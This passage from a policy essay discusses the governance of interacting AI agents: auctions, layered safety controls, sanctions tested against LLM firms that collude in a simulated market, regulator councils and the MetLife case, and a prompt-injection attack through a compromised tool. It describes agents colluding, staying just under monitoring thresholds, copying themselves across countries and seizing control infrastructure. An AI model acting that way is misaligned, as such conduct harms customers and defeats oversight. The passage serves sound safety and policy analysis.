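Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions for resources that agents share, such as computing power or priority in a queue. Each user would receive the same amount of agent currency, and agents would bid according to how much their users wanted something. If two people's agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could let the other have it for a payment, then spend the money on something its user cared about more. The aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is for nobody to prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

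Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, and such agents would probably bid better too. People without agents would also need another way to take part. Some evidence suggests that auctions can organise agents' work. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a research system in which agents bid virtual money for parts of a task and developed a division of labour without a central controller. This system provides little evidence about whether auctions would be fair or prevent harm among agents with different owners.

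A second paper by much the same team, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), starts from a more ambitious worry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. The paper proposes four layers of protection:

- *Market design* covers the rules of the market itself, including circuit breakers, fees and secure records.
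- *Baseline agent safety* sets entry requirements for each agent, such as resistance to attack and a reliable way to shut it down.
- *Monitoring and oversight* looks for dangerous patterns across the market and investigates failures.
- *Regulation* adds liability, insurance, standards and international agreements.

Besides prices, the circuit breakers in this plan could respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or to one group taking an unusual share of computing power. They would first slow down particular agents or raise their costs, and would pause all non-essential activity only if the danger was more general. Agents taking on high-stakes tasks would also have to deposit a bond, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

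Fees would make agents pay for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that added an entry to a shared database would pay more if the entry mostly repeated existing ones. In the valve maker's case, this fee would discourage agents from filling the database with copies of the false claim. It could also discourage an honest agent from confirming a true claim, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful.

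Four layers would protect much better than one if they failed independently. If each missed 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if every layer relied on the same AI model to recognise danger, as many as one in ten might get through, so the layers would need to use sufficiently different models.

Tomašev and colleagues identify two further problems. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose customers unless buyers will pay more for certified ones. The central registry and enforcement system would also give great power to whoever controls it, so companies or even the agents might try to take it over. The paper is mainly a research agenda, and many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

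### Public rules and sanctions

*Institutional AI* develops one part of this agenda. It assumes that training and written instructions may not control a capable agent that has a strong incentive to ignore them. It therefore puts the rules outside the model, in a public document that a separate program enforces. The document lists the statuses an agent can have, such as "active" or "fined", the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the ways it can return to good standing. The aim is to make compliance the most profitable choice, so that even an agent that cares only about profit would comply.

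Collusion stops paying when:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from 800 to 900 a round, and the chance of a penalty is 25%. A fine of 35% of profit is 315, which costs the firm 79 on average. That is less than the 100 the firm gains, so collusion is still profitable. A fine of 75% costs 169 on average, which makes collusion unprofitable.

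A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, tests this approach in a simulated market like the one in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each taking over one product. The researchers ran the simulation 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and public rules with sanctions. They used three small models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs.

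Under the public rules, an ordinary program checked for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output together. A firm that showed these signs got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally temporary removal from the market. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by returning to more competitive behaviour.

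The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms divided the market compared with a competitive one.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
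| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. They were also used often, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs.

Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs, with average grades of 3.2 and 3.0. Requiring competitors to use different models would therefore not have reduced collusion here.

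The result is good evidence that these agents responded to penalties, but weaker evidence that customers would benefit. The collusion grade uses the same kinds of measures that the program punished. If both firms had made equal, deliberately small amounts of each product, prices would have been high but the collusion grade would have been 0. The fall in profits doesn't establish a benefit to customers either, because the fines account for part of the fall.

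Firms could also learn to stay just inside the limits. One condition for recovering from a fine was a concentration index of no more than 0.65 (the same index that regulators use for market shares). Two firms can split a product 77–23 and still meet it. With the costs and demand reported for the original experiment, competition would produce a split of about 64–36, so firms could divide the market somewhat without breaching that condition. The researchers acknowledge this risk and the fact that a two-firm market leaves out much of real business, such as contracts and new competitors.

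Real enforcement would be harder too. The program could see both firms' output in every round and fine them without proving an agreement, which competition authorities generally can't do. It could also penalise firms for specialising in what they make most cheaply, which is often good for customers.

### Conflicts between the controls

*Institutional AI* makes all its rules public so that agents know what will happen if they break them, whereas *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hiding the exact triggers for intervention, because agents may otherwise keep their activity just below the threshold. Hiding the threshold should also weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't race to beat a halt if they don't know when it will come. But a company can't reliably comply with a rule it can't see, and it would have good reason to challenge a fine imposed under one. A regulator could publish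 the banned conduct and the penalties but keep its monitoring thresholds secret, much as tax authorities don't reveal exactly what prompts an audit.

Delays can interfere with revocation. If a marketplace holds every message for an hour to slow down a rush, it also holds the warning that a tool is malicious or the correction that the valve maker is solvent after all. Warnings and corrections could have a faster channel, but attackers would then try to send false ones through it. The channel would need to accept only signed messages from a few trusted senders, which would make protecting those senders more important.

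Common standards can also undo some of the benefit of diversity. If five banks use five different models but connect them to the market with the same protocol software, one flaw in that software could disrupt all five. Having several teams write separate versions to the same standard would make a shared flaw less likely, but each version might interpret the standard slightly differently, and agents could again disagree about what "delivery" means.

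## Who would run an additional framework

Somebody would have to resolve conflicts between controls, for example by deciding who may send warnings through the fast channel. The owner of a marketplace can do this for its own traders. Reid and colleagues find that nobody on the open internet has the authority to issue identities to all agents, order a shutdown across different owners' systems, or set rules for everyone. If an agent copied itself onto rented computers in six countries, a court could order a hosting company in its jurisdiction to delete a copy, but no authority could order all the hosts to do so.

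### Jobs that nobody has

Reid and colleagues describe several jobs that no existing organisation does for agents in open environments.

| Job | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing identities | Mature technical standards for digital credentials | A widely trusted issuer, and a reliable way to cancel a credential |
| Keeping reputation scores | Early projects | Protection against fake identities and inflated praise |
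| Halting a failure that crosses platforms | Trading halts, emergency teams for cyberattacks | A body to bring the operators together, and legal protection for them |
| Noticing when a group of agents gains unusual power | Monitoring by the owner of a single platform | Anyone with a view across platforms |
| Keeping agents' messages readable to people | Rules that a company sets for its own agents | Anyone responsible for the whole |

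The closest precedent they find for agent identities is Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to open encrypted connections to websites. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise something similar for agents, but none has taken this on. The task would also be harder, because a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address without identifying that person, whereas an agent's identity is useful for attribution only if it leads back to a principal.

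Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave lawyers and regulators to decide whether governments should step in. Their list also applies mainly to open environments, unlike a stock exchange, which already has an owner, a supervisor and the power to stop trading.

### What the main proposals would change

Goemans and colleagues would keep the present rules for models and add four layers. *System governance* would give safety duties to companies whose products are much more capable than the models inside them. *Entity governance* covers a company's internal controls, such as reporting channels and safety committees, and could extend to requiring a licence. *Agent governance* includes testing agents together, giving them identifiers and limiting what they can access. *Cloud governance* would have cloud companies watch for dangerous uses of their computers. The proposal would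 also have society prepare to withstand any harms that get past these layers.

A cloud company might notice a burst of computing or a suspicious phrase, either of which could be innocent. If both occurred together, and the customer had no known legitimate reason for them, the company might be justified in inspecting selected records. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody has studied in depth whether this is legally or commercially possible. This approach would also miss much ecosystem-level harm, since three hundred agents selling a bond need very little computing.

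The agent layer is the most relevant one, but it doesn't settle who would have the authority to require changes. If a joint test showed that two companies' pricing agents kept prices high, somebody would need the power to make at least one company change its agent. Goemans and colleagues recommend the tests but don't say who would have that power.

Hacker and colleagues would work through existing EU law. They want to widen the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and have large platforms assess themselves and their built-in AI together in a "reciprocal risk analysis", including any new risks the combination creates. Microsoft, for instance, would have to examine both how often a chatbot in its search engine is wrong and how it changes what people find. This is the easiest proposal to put into practice, because the laws and supervisors already exist. But the analysis works best when one company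 controls both the platform and the AI, because two companies whose agents meet in a market would each still lack the other's data.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers the most ambitious proposal. It builds on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, manage relations between its members and preserve its values. The paper divides each of these functions into four to derive sixteen institutions that a society of agents would need.

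Ruan compares this list with five current frameworks: the EU AI Act, Singapore's framework for agents, the Council of Europe's AI convention, an American standards initiative for agents and a risk-management profile from Berkeley. Ruan argues that even if everyone followed all five, no institution would direct investment into the society's shared needs, introduce new agents to its norms or connect the institutions that did exist. Ruan then breaks the sixteen institutions into 64 smaller functions and looks for them in the ecosystem around OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. At most 19% of the functions are present, though that figure ranges from 17% to 30% under different scoring assumptions.

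These results depend heavily on the theory. Anyone who begins with a list of sixteen necessary institutions will find any framework with fewer incomplete. One of the sixteen is an equivalent of family upbringing for agents, and nobody has shown that a stable bond market requires it. Ruan's observation about incentives is more convincing. Dozens of teams have built payment systems, wallets and marketplaces for agents, but very few have built courts or monitoring, which bring in no direct revenue.

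A fourth proposal, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), is closer to a method than an institution. Paz argues that rules often move harm elsewhere instead of removing it, so regulators should map the actors and their incentives, simulate a rule in advance, and revise it as they learn. Whoever ran an additional framework could use this method.

| Proposal | Unit | Main powers or duties | Who would run it | Relation to present law |
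|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | Models, systems, companies, agents and cloud services | Joint tests, agent identifiers, cloud monitoring | Many companies and public bodies, with no central authority | Adds layers to model rules |
| Hacker and colleagues | Models and platforms, separately and combined | Wider risk assessments | Existing EU authorities | Amends the AI Act and links it to the Digital Services Act |
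| Ruan | A whole society of agents | Constitution, membership, penalties, arbitration, shared treasury | A foundation and bodies representing those affected | Uses present frameworks as parts |
| Paz | Companies, users, institutions and the rules themselves | Mapping, simulation, regular revision | Regulators that can learn from results | Keeps risk assessment but moves away from fixed categories |

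### Wider mandates for existing regulators

The simplest arrangement would give each regulator an explicit duty to study how AI systems interact in its field, and the power to collect the data it needs. An employment regulator could track applicants whom every employer rejects, and a competition authority could test pricing agents against each other. These bodies already have staff, legal powers and experience of the relevant markets.

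Widening each regulator's mandate would work less well for the valve maker, whose trouble crossed several sectors. Each regulator could still reasonably conclude that its part was small, or that another regulator was dealing with the problem.

### What a council can do

A council of regulators could run an additional framework. After the 2008 crisis, the United States set up such a council for finance, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose members are the chiefs of regulatory agencies (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*). The council can designate a financial company that is not a bank if the company's distress could threaten American financial stability. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, then supervises that company under stricter standards. An additional AI framework could divide the work in the same way, with a council that identifies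 problems across the whole system and a regulator that imposes duties on particular companies.

The council's best-known case involved the insurer MetLife. According to the judge's opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration for designation. Council staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 for designation, with its independent insurance expert voting against. The Federal Reserve had not yet set the stricter standards that MetLife would have to meet.

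MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation for two reasons. First, the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance treated a company's vulnerability to distress as part of the assessment and defined a threat as one severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the court's complaint that the council "never projected what the losses would be" or how the market would destabilise. Second, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

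Courthouse News' *MetLife Escapes 'Too Big to Fail' Designation* reported that Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed, calling MetLife one of the largest and most interconnected companies of its kind. The government appealed, then settled in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) predicted that the ruling would make further designations harder. Two other insurers, AIG and Prudential, had not gone to court (Business Insurance, 2016), but the council released both by the end of 2018. It had already released GE Capital, a lender that sold most of its business after designation, so no company of this type was left on the list.

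Judging by the case, an authority that wanted to designate an AI model supplier would have to do more than list the supplier's customers. It would have to estimate how many lenders a fault in the model would mislead, whether other lenders could take over, and roughly how much would be lost. The calculation for the bond-selling agents, with its tipping point of two hundred, is closer to what the court wanted. The authority would also need to publish criteria it could follow, estimate the costs, and have the extra duties ready.

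It would also need a faster procedure. The council took 17 months from notifying MetLife to designating it, and the court case took another 15. An AI company could replace its main model several times in that period. Designation is therefore better suited to lasting dependence, such as many hospitals' reliance on one supplier, than to a failure that is already spreading.

The council could not simply apply this power to AI developers either. A company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities, which would exclude a general AI developer even if every American bank used its model.

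Other parts of the council's record are more encouraging. In 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not get enough votes to reform money market funds, which investors had rushed to leave in 2008. The council then proposed reforms, and the commission adopted its own version in 2014. The reform was not enough, since investors rushed out of some of these funds again in 2020, but the council had helped get a reluctant regulator to act. The council also designated eight payment and clearing systems in 2012, under a separate power, and those designations outlasted the insurers'. It is easier to show that a market depends on a clearing house than to predict the effects of an insurer's collapse. A large tool registry or identity service would probably be more like a clearing house than an insurer.

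### What voluntary bodies can do

Reid and colleagues use the term "polycentric governance" for a system in which several independent authorities govern one field. For agents, these might include identity services, tool registries and standards bodies that companies choose to join. The internet is already partly governed this way. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that the people who govern the internet should work with those who govern AI.

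Voluntary bodies can sometimes impose severe penalties. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones, including for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days of the discovery, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. They could do this without a treaty because a few browser makers controlled how most people reached the web.

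Card networks may have similar power over agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks recognise when an agent is buying something for a cardholder. A network that can recognise agents can also set rules for them and refuse payments from agents that break those rules.

Voluntary rules apply only to agents whose owners accept them. Companies can issue identities to agents on their own platforms, but they have little reason to do so for an agent that someone runs at home. An owner could also register one agent under many names and use each name to praise the others. Ruan wants to prevent powerful companies from taking over shared institutions and suggests voting systems that limit the influence of wealth. However, Ruan acknowledges that fake identities and low participation have undermined such systems in practice.

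Voluntary governance is weakest when members profit from the harm. All companies benefit from removing a malicious tool, so they have good reason to cooperate. But sellers whose agents keep prices high have no such reason to vote for a penalty, because their customers pay the higher prices.

Voluntary bodies seem best suited to handling identities, protocols and the removal of bad tools, while regulators seem best suited to handling harms that fall on outsiders. A council would be useful mainly for cases that cross sectors, but only if it could demand data, assign each case to a regulator and set a deadline. Without those powers, it could spend months discussing the valve maker while each member waited for another to act.

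### Agents in several countries

A German manufacturer's agent might run on a server in Ireland, find a Brazilian tool through an American registry, and pay a supplier in India. Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese summary of Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, describes such cross-border activity as built into how agents work. It suggests an agent's authorisation should state which countries' laws apply. That would help after a dispute but would not give any one regulator power over all five companies.

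There is no obvious global authority to run an additional framework. At the Carnegie Endowment event *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*, Patrick, Singer and Velasco (2026) asked whether the United Nations or anyone else could provide rules for agents. Ruan's model is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, which began in 1998 when about 150 million people were online. But the US Department of Commerce backed ICANN, and Ruan accepts that networks of agents have no equivalent backer.

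Governments can still control access to their own markets. The EU could require every agent that sells to European consumers, wherever its owner lives, to carry a recognised identity, and could make marketplaces and payment companies check it. This would do little about agents that never deal with European customers but affect prices that Europeans pay.

Partial cooperation can be useful too. Suppose the three hundred bond-selling agents operate in three countries, with a hundred in each. No country's supervisor would see enough agents to worry about. If two supervisors shared their counts, they would see two hundred, the tipping point, even if the third refused to take part. They would not need to exchange company names or selling rules. Stopping the sales would be harder, because a halt in two countries might push sellers into the third, the kind of displacement Paz warns about.

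### A worked case: the compromised tool

Reid and colleagues describe an attack on a tool that many companies' agents use, such as a market data feed. The attacker hides instructions in the tool's answers. Some agents follow them and others pass them on in summaries. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations with no business relationship are following the instructions. The example shows how an authority could start with a limit for the whole system and turn it into duties for particular companies.

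Suppose the instructions have reached ten organisations when the first one notices, and the number doubles every 20 minutes. They will reach 80 organisations after an hour and 5,120 after three hours. An authority that wants to keep the number to about 80 has an hour, which it could divide as follows.

| Organisation | Duty |
|---|---|
| Tool publisher | Sign every release and protect the signing key |
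| Model provider | Test whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a tool's answers |
| Deployer that notices the attack | Report it to the registry within 20 minutes |
| Registry | Vet updates, and suspend a reported tool within 20 minutes |
| Every deployer | Make agents check the list of suspended tools at least every 20 minutes |
| Authority | Set the time limits, run drills and hear appeals |

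Each company can tell whether it has met its duty, and the authority can check the logs. If the registry took two hours to suspend the tool, the authority could fine the registry without first working out which of several thousand organisations caused which loss. If everyone met the deadlines and the damage was still serious, nobody would be at fault, but the authority would know that its limits were too loose.

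No company could have worked out the right deadline alone. If the number of organisations reached by the instructions doubled every ten minutes instead, it would rise to 640 after an hour's delay. To keep it to 80, the authority would have to halve all three time limits, even though no company had become less careful.

The registry would need legal protection for suspending a tool in good faith. An honest publisher would also need protection, because a competitor could make a false report to get the publisher's tool suspended. Ruan warns that a half-built system can be worse than none if it excludes members without giving them a way to appeal. The authority could let the registry suspend a tool immediately but require a review within a day.

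A voluntary body could run much the same system through contracts, with loss of access to the registry as the penalty. It would have more trouble acting against the registry itself.

### Objections to having a framework at all

One objection to an additional framework is that it is too early for one. Systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026, and much of the evidence for ecosystem-level harm comes from simulations. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that new layers of governance would spread resources thinly and create an inefficient patchwork, but reply that waiting for rules on AI models to fail would leave everyone unprepared. Reid and colleagues add that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build while open networks of agents are still forming, and may be impossible to add later.

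Early rules can also be wrong, as o1 showed for thresholds based on training computation. The best first steps are ones that are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, such as common identifiers, joint tests and shared incident reports. Caps on a model's market share can wait until there is better evidence that they help.

*An additional framework would duplicate existing duties.* Hacker and colleagues report concern that the Digital Services Act already overlaps with financial, media, election and AI rules, which could lead to conflicting risk assessments. A model supplier that serves banks, hospitals and a social network could face the same questions from several authorities. If five regulators each asked 40 suppliers for a list of major customers, the suppliers would send 200 reports, compared with 40 if the regulators shared one register. A new authority should therefore have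 to use information that another regulator already holds, and leave the assessment of individual models to the AI Office or its equivalent. Some duplication would remain because regulators often need slightly different facts.

An additional framework could make developers less accountable. A company whose model caused harm could blame the ecosystem, and a regulator with a small staff might spend less time on individual models. There is some reason for suspicion, since the proposal by Goemans and colleagues came mostly from employees of Google DeepMind, a developer that could benefit if duties moved to cloud companies and product makers. Goemans and colleagues do state that the new layers should complement model rules, not replace them.

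The law could state explicitly that a failure elsewhere in the system is no defence for a company that breached its own duty. It could also require investigators to look for a defective component first. They would have found one in the CrowdStrike outage but not in the bond sell-off, which stricter duties on model developers would have done little to prevent.

*"Ecosystem" is too vague to bind anyone, and regulators can't fine an ecosystem.* Critics make similar complaints about "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues cite critics who say the Digital Services Act lacks a core definition of the term, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2016) saw the MetLife case as a sign of how hard it is for regulators to define systemic risk on a clear empirical basis.

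Hacker and colleagues list four features to look for: large scale, harm to a group that exceeds the sum of individual harms, damage that may be irreversible, and complex connections through which a failure can spread. These are a reasonable guide to what an authority should investigate, but they are too vague to justify a fine, since two experts could easily disagree about whether a loss of public trust is irreversible.

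But the binding rules don't have to use the word "ecosystem". A law could cover, say, every registry whose tools more than 10,000 agents use, as the Digital Services Act covers platforms with 45 million users. The registry would have to suspend a reported tool within 20 minutes, which is as clear as most rules in banking. The authority would still have to justify the threshold and the time limit with evidence, and a registry that thought the evidence was weak could challenge them in court, as MetLife did.
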